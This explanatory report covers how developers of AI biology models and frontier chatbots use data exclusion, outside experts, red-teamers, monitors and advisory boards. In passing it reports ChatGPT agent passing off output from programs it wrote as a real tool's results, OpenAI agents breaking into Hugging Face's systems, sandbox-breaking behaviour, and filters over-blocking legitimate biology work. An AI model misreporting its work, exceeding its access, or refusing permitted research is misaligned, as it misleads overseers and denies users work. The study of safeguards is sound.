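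To test the effect, the developers reused an existing benchmark of model performance as a safety test. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) called this approach promising at a time when very few public methods existed for evaluating the risks of biological models. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that removing viral proteins noticeably reduced ESM3's scores on virus-related tasks. Reusing a benchmark takes little effort, and other laboratories can repeat the test. But the benchmark measures how well a model predicts, so someone who knows viruses still has to decide how low a score is low enough. EvolutionaryScale didn't say in its announcement who made that decision. The company then released the weights and code of a 1.4-billion-parameter version, which it calls "small but powerful and safe" on its website.

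### Evo 2

The Arc Institute and the chipmaker NVIDIA trained Evo 2, with collaborators at three Californian universities, on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from more than 128,000 genomes. In *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), Arc says the scientists considered ethics and safety risks and excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. In the next sentence it says that Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine and a co-author, and members of her laboratory "assisted the team to implement responsible development and deployment". Arc doesn't say that she proposed the exclusion, though readers could easily infer from the two sentences that her group's help led to it. It also doesn't say when she became involved or what worried her.

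The first Evo's training data also excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including animals, plants and fungi), according to a comparison table from NVIDIA. The exclusion probably made little difference then, because that model was trained only on bacteria and the viruses that infect them. For Evo 2, the team added the genomes of humans, plants and other eukaryotes, so keeping the exclusion left a deliberate gap in an otherwise broad collection. It is unclear from Arc's statement whether Hernandez-Boussard's group argued for keeping the exclusion, helped design the tests or worked on something else.

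The views of some team members on the risks are better documented. Hernandez-Boussard and two other Evo 2 co-authors, Jassi Pannu and Madelena Ng, helped write *AI and biosecurity* in 2024. It argued against relying on voluntary measures, partly because academics were under pressure to publish quickly and there was no standard way to evaluate risk. So people with known concerns took part in the project, although this doesn't show that their concerns determined the training data. They could contribute expertise, but as co-authors they had a stake in the Evo 2 paper and lacked an outside reviewer's independence.

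Accounts of what the team excluded also differ. Arc's word "pathogens" would normally include bacteria and parasites. NVIDIA and Bloomfield and colleagues mention only viruses that infect eukaryotes, while Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* mentions only viruses that infect humans. NVIDIA and Bloomfield and colleagues are probably right, since NVIDIA helped build the model and two Evo 2 co-authors, Pannu and Hernandez-Boussard, also wrote the paper with Bloomfield. If so, the team excluded less than Arc's wording suggests, but still excluded viruses that infect crops and livestock.

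According to ScienceBlog, the team tested the result in two ways. It measured the model's performance on eukaryotic viruses, which was poor and on certain tasks no better than chance. It also reported red-teaming, in which attempts to obtain proteins from disease-causing viruses produced sequences the team called "effectively random". This is more informative than a benchmark alone, because someone tried to get the harmful result. ScienceBlog doesn't say whether any of those testers came from outside. Arc then published the weights, the training data and the code for training and running the model. The researchers warned that keeping such models safe would take continuing work as they became more capable.

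### Why leaving data out works, and what it costs

Models such as ESM3 and Evo 2 learn by predicting missing pieces of biological sequences, and they improve by finding patterns across many related examples. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect biological tools to keep depending on large datasets in this way. Many viral proteins have few close relatives in cellular organisms, so a model trained without a family of viruses has little basis for predictions about it. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on governing such models, draws the same conclusion from Evo 2, where removing viral sequences from the training data weakened both its general ability to model human viruses and its predictions about them.

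The Evo 2 team kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, in the training data. Scientists have since used the model to design new bacteriophages, and 16 of the 285 designs they synthesised worked, according to *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* (Aharony, 2026). Designing a bacteriophage is very different from designing a virus that infects people, but the contrast with the "effectively random" output supports the idea that training data matters a great deal.

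Much of the harm from this exclusion falls on vaccine and virus researchers. In its announcement, EvolutionaryScale praises earlier ESM models for the kind of work that the exclusion makes harder. BioNTech and the AI company InstaDeep adapted one to coronavirus proteins and flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Other scientists used ESM models to improve antibodies against the virus. *Pathogen genomic surveillance and the AI revolution* describes two further projects that combined ESM-2 with genetic data from Covid-19 surveillance to study how the virus was evolving.

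Evo 2 is also less useful to a plant virologist trying to protect a crop, although most of the worry is about human pandemics. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, argues that developers and policymakers should weigh every safeguard against its effect on beneficial research, such as vaccine development. That is difficult here because, although a benchmark can show how much accuracy a model has lost on viruses, nobody can easily count the vaccine projects that scientists abandoned or ran with a weaker tool as a result.

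### A small open model and larger ones on a server

EvolutionaryScale offered ESM3 in small, medium and large sizes through an API but published the weights of only a small version. The largest model has 98 billion parameters, 70 times as many as the open one. The company reports that larger versions solve harder design problems, so it kept the model that is best at design on its own servers.

Filtering the open model's training data reduces what it can do for anyone who downloads it. Keeping the larger models on a server leaves their abilities intact, so it only helps if the company monitors how people use them. NTI recommends that platforms combine APIs with oversight. According to Epoch AI, EvolutionaryScale filtered viral data for the open-weights version of ESM3. This suggests that the company relied on controlling access to the larger models, though its announcement doesn't say so.

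In the announcement, EvolutionaryScale also did not give safety as its reason for using an API. It said it would give early access first to people whose work had the most potential to advance science, which is a test of merit rather than trustworthiness. In January 2025 it opened the API to scientists in universities and industry as a public trial. It was also developing versions for drug design, so it had a commercial reason to keep the best models to itself, much as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3.

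Epoch AI notes that further training of an open model can restore an ability that the developer left out, which is the main limit of filtering. This limit matters more for Evo 2 than for ESM3, because Arc published all of Evo 2's weights, including the 40-billion-parameter version, and kept no stronger model on a server. Arc therefore relies almost entirely on filtering to reduce risk. Withholding larger models is also an unreliable safeguard across the field, since Aharony points out that they do not consistently outperform smaller ones in several classes of biological model.

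The ESM team has since moved to Biohub, the research organisation that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg founded, and has released more open models. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026), one of them helped produce proteins that laboratory tests confirmed bind to five disease targets in cancer and immunology. Another is more than four times the size of the open ESM3. In its model card, *ESMC 6B*, Biohub says that its own safety team assesses its models before release and that risk assessments informed its decision to publish the weights. This is evidence of internal review, not of outside advice.

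### Biosecurity Data Levels

Other developers have chosen to keep human pathogens in their training data. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a virus model of the same name, explains that only 0.2% of the viruses used infect humans and that the developers judged the risk to be low. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* argues that its models are less risky than Evo because they produce numerical summaries for analysis and do not generate new sequences. Both judgements may be right, but the people who made them also wanted to publish their models. The low rate of documented safeguards suggests that most developers may never make such a judgement.

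In February 2026, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed in *Science* that controls should begin with the data (*Biological data governance in an age of AI*). They build on a statement from the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, in which more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls to keep AI from being used for harm. Two of the co-authors, Hernandez-Boussard and Pannu, had worked on Evo 2 and were asking for a system in which developers would no longer decide on data controls alone. Two months earlier, Pannu (2025) had testified to Congress, asking legislators to have the White House science office write a targeted framework for controlling biological data.

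Several of the same people wrote *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | Data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
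| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must have an accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits, from virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand |

The names resemble those of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. Each level adds controls to those of the level below. At the top two levels, scientists would bring their code to a trusted research environment, a secure system that keeps the data inside and releases only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already use patient records this way through a platform called OpenSAFELY.

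A scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. An independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as laboratories with government grants, unlike much of US oversight of risky research.

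These rules would apply only to newly created data. This is practical, since nobody can recall sequences that thousands of laboratories have already copied, but the proposal would not have changed ESM3 or Evo 2. The data their developers left out was largely BDL-1 material that was already public, and another developer could still train on it. Epoch AI found 38 models that used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, and the proposal would not restrict what such collections already contain. The proposal is mainly a way to stop future models from gaining abilities that depend on data nobody has produced yet. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the most sensitive data would also make it less worrying to publish a model's weights.

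### Objections to the proposal

The most serious doubt is whether a model's ability depends on the restricted data. Living things share ancestry, so a model may learn from one group of organisms something that applies to another. Aharony argues that restricting viral data alone may accomplish little if models can acquire the relevant abilities from distant organisms. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important. Several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses thrive. If models can generalise from large amounts of such data, they write, the framework will need revision. The results from ESM3 and Evo 2 support the proposal for now, because omitting data clearly hurt both models' performance. But these results concern BDL-1 data and only two models, and they provide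 little evidence about the upper levels, where the strictest controls would apply.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, says that tiered access conflicts with the need to share data quickly during outbreaks. The Science article raises the same problem. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. That would help once everyone agrees that an outbreak is under way, but it might come too late for the first weeks, when a few laboratories have unusual samples and are unsure what they mean.

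Researchers also have reason to fear delay. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues cite this record and propose deadlines and appeals in response. They admit that secure environments with enough computing power for AI are expensive, and want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. EBRC (2026) describes current rules for access to biological data as a patchwork of incompatible requirements and recommends a single data-use agreement. Five new levels could replace some of those requirements or add to them, depending on who writes the rules.

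Restricting data may also make models harder to check. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that when a dataset is inaccessible, outsiders cannot easily tell what a model trained on it can do. With Evo 2, anyone can inspect the training data and see what is missing. Far fewer reviewers could examine a model trained on BDL-4 data inside a secure environment, and Bloomfield and colleagues would not let the weights of models trained on high-hazard data leave that environment. This is a sensible way to contain the model, but it makes review depend more on the few experts who are allowed in.

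Bloomfield and colleagues say the framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Until then, a laboratory in a country without them could publish the same kind of data openly, and developers everywhere could train on it.

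## How do makers of general-purpose models use biology experts?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind routinely consult biology experts before releasing a new general-purpose model. The experts help describe how someone might misuse the model, write and grade tests of its biology knowledge, and try to get dangerous help from it. They also comment on whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has promised stronger safeguards. The company chooses the experts, and its staff make the decisions. The experts' input has clearly changed the safeguards on some of these models, but none of the releases described below required their consent.

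### Anthropic's 2023 project

In *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic described six months of work with biosecurity experts, who spent more than 150 hours testing its model. They first worked out what would make its answers dangerous. An attacker usually has to combine many pieces of information, most of which must be right, so the experts asked how accurate the model would need to be, and how often. They then learned to write jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and worked with a private version that lacked the monitoring Anthropic applies to the public one. The company used their knowledge to develop tests it could repeat on later models.

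The model Anthropic tested sometimes produced accurate, detailed information at an expert's level, rarely in most areas but more often in a few. Anthropic thought this would probably help a real attacker only a little, but it expected serious risks within two to three years if nobody acted. It also found that changes in training and automatic filters made harmful output less likely, and said it was already using such measures in its public model. Anthropic's account links expert work to a safeguard more clearly than anything Google DeepMind has published for AlphaFold 3 or Arc has published for Evo 2. But Anthropic did not name the experts or say how many there were, and it shared the detailed findings with governments and other developers rather than publishing them. It also called for new, impartial organisations to do this kind of testing.

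### Who chooses the experts and who decides

OpenAI gave a fuller account of the process in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism first helped it describe the threat, and their advice also shaped its tests and usage policies. One of their contributions is easy to identify. OpenAI's threshold was about novices making known biological threats. While the company was preparing ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, experts pointed out that the model might also help people who were already skilled. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it added this danger to its threat model and took measures against it before launch. (A system card is a company's report on a model's tests and safeguards.)

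Experts then help write the tests. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific worked with OpenAI on questions about practical laboratory knowledge that people usually learn from colleagues or by trial and error. Nineteen scientists with doctorates took another test to provide a human baseline. Anthropic uses tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, which had already given one of its problems to 57 people. The model's maker decides which scores are worrying. For Dyno's problem, Anthropic set its lower threshold at the 75th percentile of the human participants and its upper threshold at the best participant's score.

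Red-teaming is harder to staff. OpenAI found that most people who are good at breaking models can't judge whether a biological answer is dangerous, while most biologists have little practice at breaking models. The company recruits both and pairs them for the most sophisticated attempts.

After testing, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, advises the company's leaders on whether to launch, and a committee of the board oversees their decision. Anthropic's specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Google DeepMind's process is broadly similar. Its biologists work with outside partners on threats and tests, and an internal forum approves releases.

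### OpenAI's 2025 warning and biodefence summit

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach "High" capability in biology, meaning that they could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training who wanted to create a biological or chemical threat. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that the company expected this of some successors to o3, its reasoning model at the time (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). He was more worried about people copying threats that experts already know well than about people inventing new ones.

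OpenAI also announced a biodefence summit for July, where selected government researchers and non-governmental organisations would discuss dual-use risks and how its models could speed up defensive research. The summit was a consultation about policy and partnerships, and OpenAI did not present it as a review of any particular model. NTI's *Risky Business* later praised it as good practice. OpenAI has continued the defensive work and in May 2026 announced Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for trusted developers, according to its *Biodefense in the intelligence age*.

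### What experts found in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, a month after the warning. It reported tests by several outside groups. Some used a version without refusals to see what the model could do, and others attacked the version the public would get.

| Group | Task | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Experts from Signature Science, a national-security contractor | Test whether the unprotected model helps design new threats | It summarised published work well but gave no significant help beyond existing resources |
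| Eight SecureBio staff | Compare the unprotected model with o3 | It did better on tasks that require searching many sources, in ways that would help an attacker |
| Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts | Use the unprotected model for three to five hours each and rate it | It could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience |
| Sixteen red-teamers with relevant doctorates | Get past the safeguards | 16 of their 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds |
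| FAR.AI, a safety research group | Get past the safeguards, in 40 hours of testing | It found three partial weaknesses, but the model resisted better than comparable ones |
| UK AI Security Institute | Get past the safeguards, with inside information | It found seven attacks that worked across many requests |

The groups that tested the unprotected model reached different conclusions partly because they were asking different questions. Signature Science looked at the design of new threats, which is harder than helping someone with a known one. It was also unclear who would benefit. The seven experts thought an undergraduate would still lack practical skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. They were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying. In a small trial, novices answered questions about known threats with and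 without the model, and OpenAI found no large effect.

OpenAI acknowledged that none of this proved the model met the definition of High, but applied the High safeguards anyway on the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group. It reasoned that recent models had been close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together carry a model over it. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The *GPT-5 System Card* reports the same decision for the main GPT-5 reasoning model.

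OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed instructions on dual-use work. Automatic monitors checked all traffic, human reviewers could ban users, and the company offered rewards for reports of new jailbreaks. Outside testers helped improve these safeguards. OpenAI fixed the faults behind all seven of the institute's attacks. Red-teamers could also report answers as dangerous, but OpenAI decided whether they were. It reviewed their 16 worst submissions and either fixed the problem or decided that its policy allowed the content.

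OpenAI tuned the monitors to catch as much dangerous content as possible and accepted that they would block some of scientists' harmless work. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the main monitor caught about 84% of what it should have blocked, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. The red-teamers also reported 25 cases in which the model was too cautious.

### From "it can't" to "the safeguards are sufficient"

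Companies could argue that earlier models weren't capable enough to be dangerous. Experts support this kind of claim when they try to do something dangerous with a model without safeguards and fail. In 2025, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reported that experts' conclusions about Claude 3.7 Sonnet were mixed, and that even the best plan a participant made with the model contained mistakes that would cause it to fail.

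Once a company assumes that the model is capable, it needs evidence that the safeguards will work, and gathering that evidence takes different skills. A virologist can recognise a dangerous answer but may be poor at finding the prompt that produces it. In a later assessment of OpenAI models, SecureBio acknowledged that its staff had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaks, so they could not say whether a highly motivated user would get past the safeguards.

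The newer claim is also less stable, because someone may find a new jailbreak the day after launch. OpenAI accepts this but argues that causing severe harm would take weeks or months of persistent use, which gives the company time to notice the user and fix the weakness. Much depends on that estimate being right, because banning an account the next day would achieve little if an attacker could get everything important in an afternoon. OpenAI based the estimate on the threat model it developed with outside experts.

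Thresholds also matter less to a company that already has the safeguards they require. Anthropic says that in such cases it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold. That is reasonable for safety, but it gives outsiders less information about what the model can do.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of vetted partners. In the *System Card* (2026) for both, Anthropic assessed the model against two thresholds. CB-1 means the model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 means it can replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to making new weapons of this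 kind.

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1, as it had with many earlier models. The decision on CB-2 was much closer. The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise run by the firm Frontier Design, in which six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in language models to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the microbiologists' teams did better than all three plant-disease teams. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours, and independent graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

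That result is striking, but six teams is a very small sample. If specialist training made no difference, general teams would take the top two places one time in five. All six teams also had the model, so nobody measured how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

Other experts gave Anthropic reasons to make the opposite decision. A panel from Deloitte found the model better overall than its predecessor, and several reviewers said it did work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But reviewers also found that it rarely produced truly new ideas, tended to produce overcomplicated designs, and sometimes carried out a plan after identifying flaws in it. In a separate trial, five teams of three people used it to develop catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Chemists complained that it made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures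 as confidently as real ones.

Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, but accepted that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It gave weight to the weaknesses that reviewers had found, and to its experience that AI does worse in real work than in tests. It could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work. Someone else could have reached a different decision from the same evidence.

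The ruling had less practical effect than it might have had, because Anthropic added new biology safeguards anyway. Automatic filters redirected almost all biology questions from Fable 5 to an older, less capable model. Anthropic said these measures significantly reduced the risk, but that a determined state might still have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights.

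The company later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched with filters it knew would frustrate biologists because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the rules for what the filters block and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. In August, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology questions to a less capable model. Fable 5 still would not answer many questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

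Anthropic made similar judgements about the next two versions. In September it decided "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Outside testers of Mythos 5.2, released in November, included Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, although the filters still stopped most biology research tasks.

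The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the new model's biology results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In an exercise on bacteriophages, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model, but no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, and asked the company to say what score would have changed its mind. Expert evidence is more useful when a company names that score beforehand, because it is then harder for the company to dismiss a result that reaches it. Anthropic can also change the threshold itself, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated version among its policy changes.

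### How this differs from specialised tools

For ChatGPT agent, the SecureBio staff, the seven invited experts and the 16 red-teamers total 31 people, if nobody served twice. Arc named one professor and her laboratory for Evo 2. OpenAI and Anthropic have more money and staff, and they also have written thresholds for when an expert's finding requires action. Protein-design teams usually have no agreed point at which a biologist's warning about their model would require them to act.

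Control after release may matter even more. Anthropic could relax Fable 5's filters in August because the model runs on servers the company controls. It can also block individual users, and in September 2026 it said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Arc cannot change the copies of Evo 2 that people have downloaded or stop anyone from using them.

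This control doesn't extend to other companies' models. Anthropic warned in 2023 that people might extract dangerous abilities from small or specialised models built on openly available weights. General-purpose models may also use specialised ones. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a protein-design tool, the agent could not install it, wrote substitute programs and presented their output as if it came from the real tool. A more capable agent might succeed, and its developer would then also have to consider what the tool can do.

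### Can companies choose their own reviewers?

The main objection to this system is that a company picks the reviewers, controls what they test and summarises their findings. A reviewer who wants to be invited back has some reason to soften criticism. Even without that pressure, a company may prefer people who share its view of the risk. OpenAI names several organisations in the ChatGPT agent card but not the seven invited experts, and it doesn't say how much it paid anyone. The card is also a public summary, whereas the Safety Advisory Group based its finding that the safeguards were sufficient on a longer internal report. Anthropic says it ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5 itself.

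Reviewers also depend on the company for a working model. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began giving short, quick answers, and its scores on two tests fell below o3's. Outsiders cannot test some claims at all. A forum post, *ChatGPT Agent*, complained that OpenAI's standard for protection against theft was so vague that a claim to have met it was "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

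OpenAI and Anthropic answer that detailed findings could help an attacker, and some could. Both companies also publish unwelcome results. OpenAI reported the institute's seven attacks and FAR.AI's warning that the company's monitoring could be a single point of failure. Anthropic reported the crop exercise, the best evidence against its ruling. Given these disclosures, the summaries are probably not just advertising, but readers can't tell what the companies left out.

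When outside testers publish their own reports, readers can compare them with the company's account. SecureBio reported in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that this later OpenAI model gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, though it still needed human input. The version with safeguards refused a hazardous task that the version without them usually completed.

Government institutes are more independent still, because they don't rely on AI companies for income. OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute early access to ChatGPT agent. It let the British testers see the monitors' reasoning and the text of its policies, which an ordinary attacker would not have. They found their seven attacks over four rounds, while OpenAI made repairs. But OpenAI supplied the biology questions, and it did not say that either institute could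 delay the launch.

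## What power does an external advisory board have?

An external advisory board has only the powers that the developer or a government gives it, and it can rarely do more than advise. Its influence depends partly on whether members see test results before a release and whether they may publish their disagreement.

A standing board could be more independent than the testers whom OpenAI and Anthropic choose for each new model, because members with fixed terms have less reason to worry about being invited back. But Google DeepMind's account of AlphaFold 3 and the announcements of ESM3 and Evo 2 don't mention an external board, and an internal council reviewed AlphaFold 3. These sources therefore give no evidence that an external board influenced how the three tools were released. They also don't show that boards are rare at biology companies such as Profluent or Cradle, since a developer can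 have a board without mentioning it at a launch. Two better-documented boards worked on other subjects. A Google council on AI ethics lasted nine days, and another board advised the US government on two bird flu papers.

### What a board needs

A board's mandate determines whether anyone can tell if the developer followed its advice. If a company asks its board a specific question, such as whether to publish the weights of a particular model, outsiders can compare the answer with what the company did. General perspectives on responsible innovation are too vague to check this way, so a company can receive them and change nothing.

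A developer that can appoint and dismiss board members can choose people who are likely to agree with it and remove those who don't. Fixed terms help, as does a rule that the developer must give reasons for a dismissal. Biosecurity is also a small field, and a specialist may depend on the developer for consulting fees, grants or access to its models. Paying members through a third party would remove some of this pressure, but they might still hope for future work from the developer.

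Board members also need to see unreleased results, including the bad ones, and to hear about a model before training, while the team can still choose its data. EBRC's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a reply to questions from a US government institute, proposed stepping in even earlier, when somebody applies for public money to build a model that could cross a danger threshold. A panel of AI researchers and biosecurity experts would review the proposal and could recommend safeguards to build in.

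Board members will have to keep some of what they learn secret, but a confidentiality agreement can let them publish the result of a vote, their reasons in general terms and the developer's reply. EBRC also wanted experts to report on whether their evaluations had changed a model's safeguards. Such a report on AlphaFold 3 would have settled most of the doubts about what its 50 experts contributed.

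A developer may have no obligations to its advisory board, or it may have to respond to the board's advice in writing, wait a set time before releasing a tool, or follow the advice. Having to respond adds little work and makes advice awkward to ignore, but a developer that doesn't mind the embarrassment can still go ahead with the release.

### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included a behavioural economist, a philosopher and a former US diplomat, but no biologist. They were to meet four times that year, starting in April, and Google planned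 to publish a report summarising their discussions.

Within a week, according to Time, one person had declined the invitation and Google staff had petitioned against another. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) identifies the second person as the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think-tank. A drone company executive's membership also revived concerns about military uses of AI. On 4 April, probably before the council had met, Google added a note to Walker's post saying that it was ending the council, which could not work as intended "in the current environment".

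The episode therefore can't show whether Google would have taken the council's advice, but it does show how weak a board is when the developer picks its members and can dissolve it. The council's terms were also weak, since Walker promised members neither access to unreleased products nor a reply to their advice. A biosecurity board with a narrow mandate and members chosen for a known specialism would give critics less to object to. But if the board is also supposed to speak for the public, people will argue about who sits on it, and the developer should expect that before announcing the names.

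### The bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US government on research someone could misuse. In October 2011 it received two unpublished papers on H5N1, a bird flu that health officials feared might start spreading between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research.

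The board's members spent five and a half weeks on the papers, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, an article reprinted from Nature. On 21 November, they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended such a restriction before. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked redaction but decided the work was too easy to repeat. California Healthline's *Government Panel Asks Journals To Omit Details of Avian Flu Research* reported that the recommendation was unanimous. The government accepted it and asked Science and Nature to leave out the details, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011).

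Four months later, on 29 and 30 March 2012, the board considered revised versions of both papers and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the revised papers would not let anyone misuse the work in the near term. They also thought the data could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation on pandemic flu. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone who wanted to misuse the work, and doubted that surveillance systems were good enough to use the data soon.

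The board reversed its position partly because of new information. At a World Health Organization meeting in February, the scientists had made clear that the altered viruses did not necessarily kill the ferrets. The board had also lost its preferred option, selective sharing. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told members that export-control rules and foreign freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set this up quickly. That left a choice between publishing in full and not publishing at all. Paul Keim, the acting chair, and several colleagues later told Nature's reporters that they would still have preferred controlled access to some of the data.

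A board for an AI biology tool could easily end up in the same position. It may recommend managed access, but if the developer has no server to host the model and no way to check users, the board can only choose between releasing the weights publicly and not releasing the model at all.

The NSABB had so few options because it saw the papers so late. The NIH had commissioned and funded the work years earlier, after a panel of flu experts set research priorities. One panel member recalled that the group paid close attention to laboratory safety but hardly discussed misuse. By the time the papers reached the NSABB, Fouchier had already presented his results at a conference. The board had recommended in 2007 that institutions report risks of misuse at the start of a project, but little came of it because scientists resisted new procedures. In 2012, the NSABB repeated that these problems need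 attention early in research, well before a manuscript is ready. On the first day of the March meeting, the government issued a policy requiring federal agencies to identify and monitor risky projects they fund. Many teams building biology models would probably first think of asking for advice at the equivalent stage, when the model is trained and a paper is ready to submit.

The board's independence was also in doubt. The NIH had paid for the flu research, ran the board and funded scientists who sat on it. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, told Nature he had considered the risk of offending his funder but had followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious-disease institute, called the idea of revenge "preposterous". Michael Osterholm, a public-health researcher on the board, complained in a leaked letter that the presentations in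 March had been one-sided in favour of publication, but the NIH official who directed the board disagreed.

Eleven of the board's original members, including Keim, Casadevall, Imperiale and Osterholm, lost their seats in 2014. The NIH had not convened the board for about two years. The members had served since 2005, so this may have been ordinary turnover, but they had no say in it.

The US health secretary, not the NSABB, made the final decision, and the Dutch government reviewed Fouchier's work separately, as CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported. Still, anyone can read how the board split and why.

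### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a company with access to its internal systems. Advisers usually comment on evidence the company gives them, while an embedded evaluator can search for evidence and publish the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit embedded evaluators in September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, that summer. Neither company has announced that its evaluators can stop a release.

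Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reported that staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six of them have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can challenge a redaction in public.

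Specialists in biological weapons currently have less freedom than METR to publish an unwelcome finding. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose tests Anthropic already used, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish, though the company told Reuters that it would consider expanding these rights after the review.

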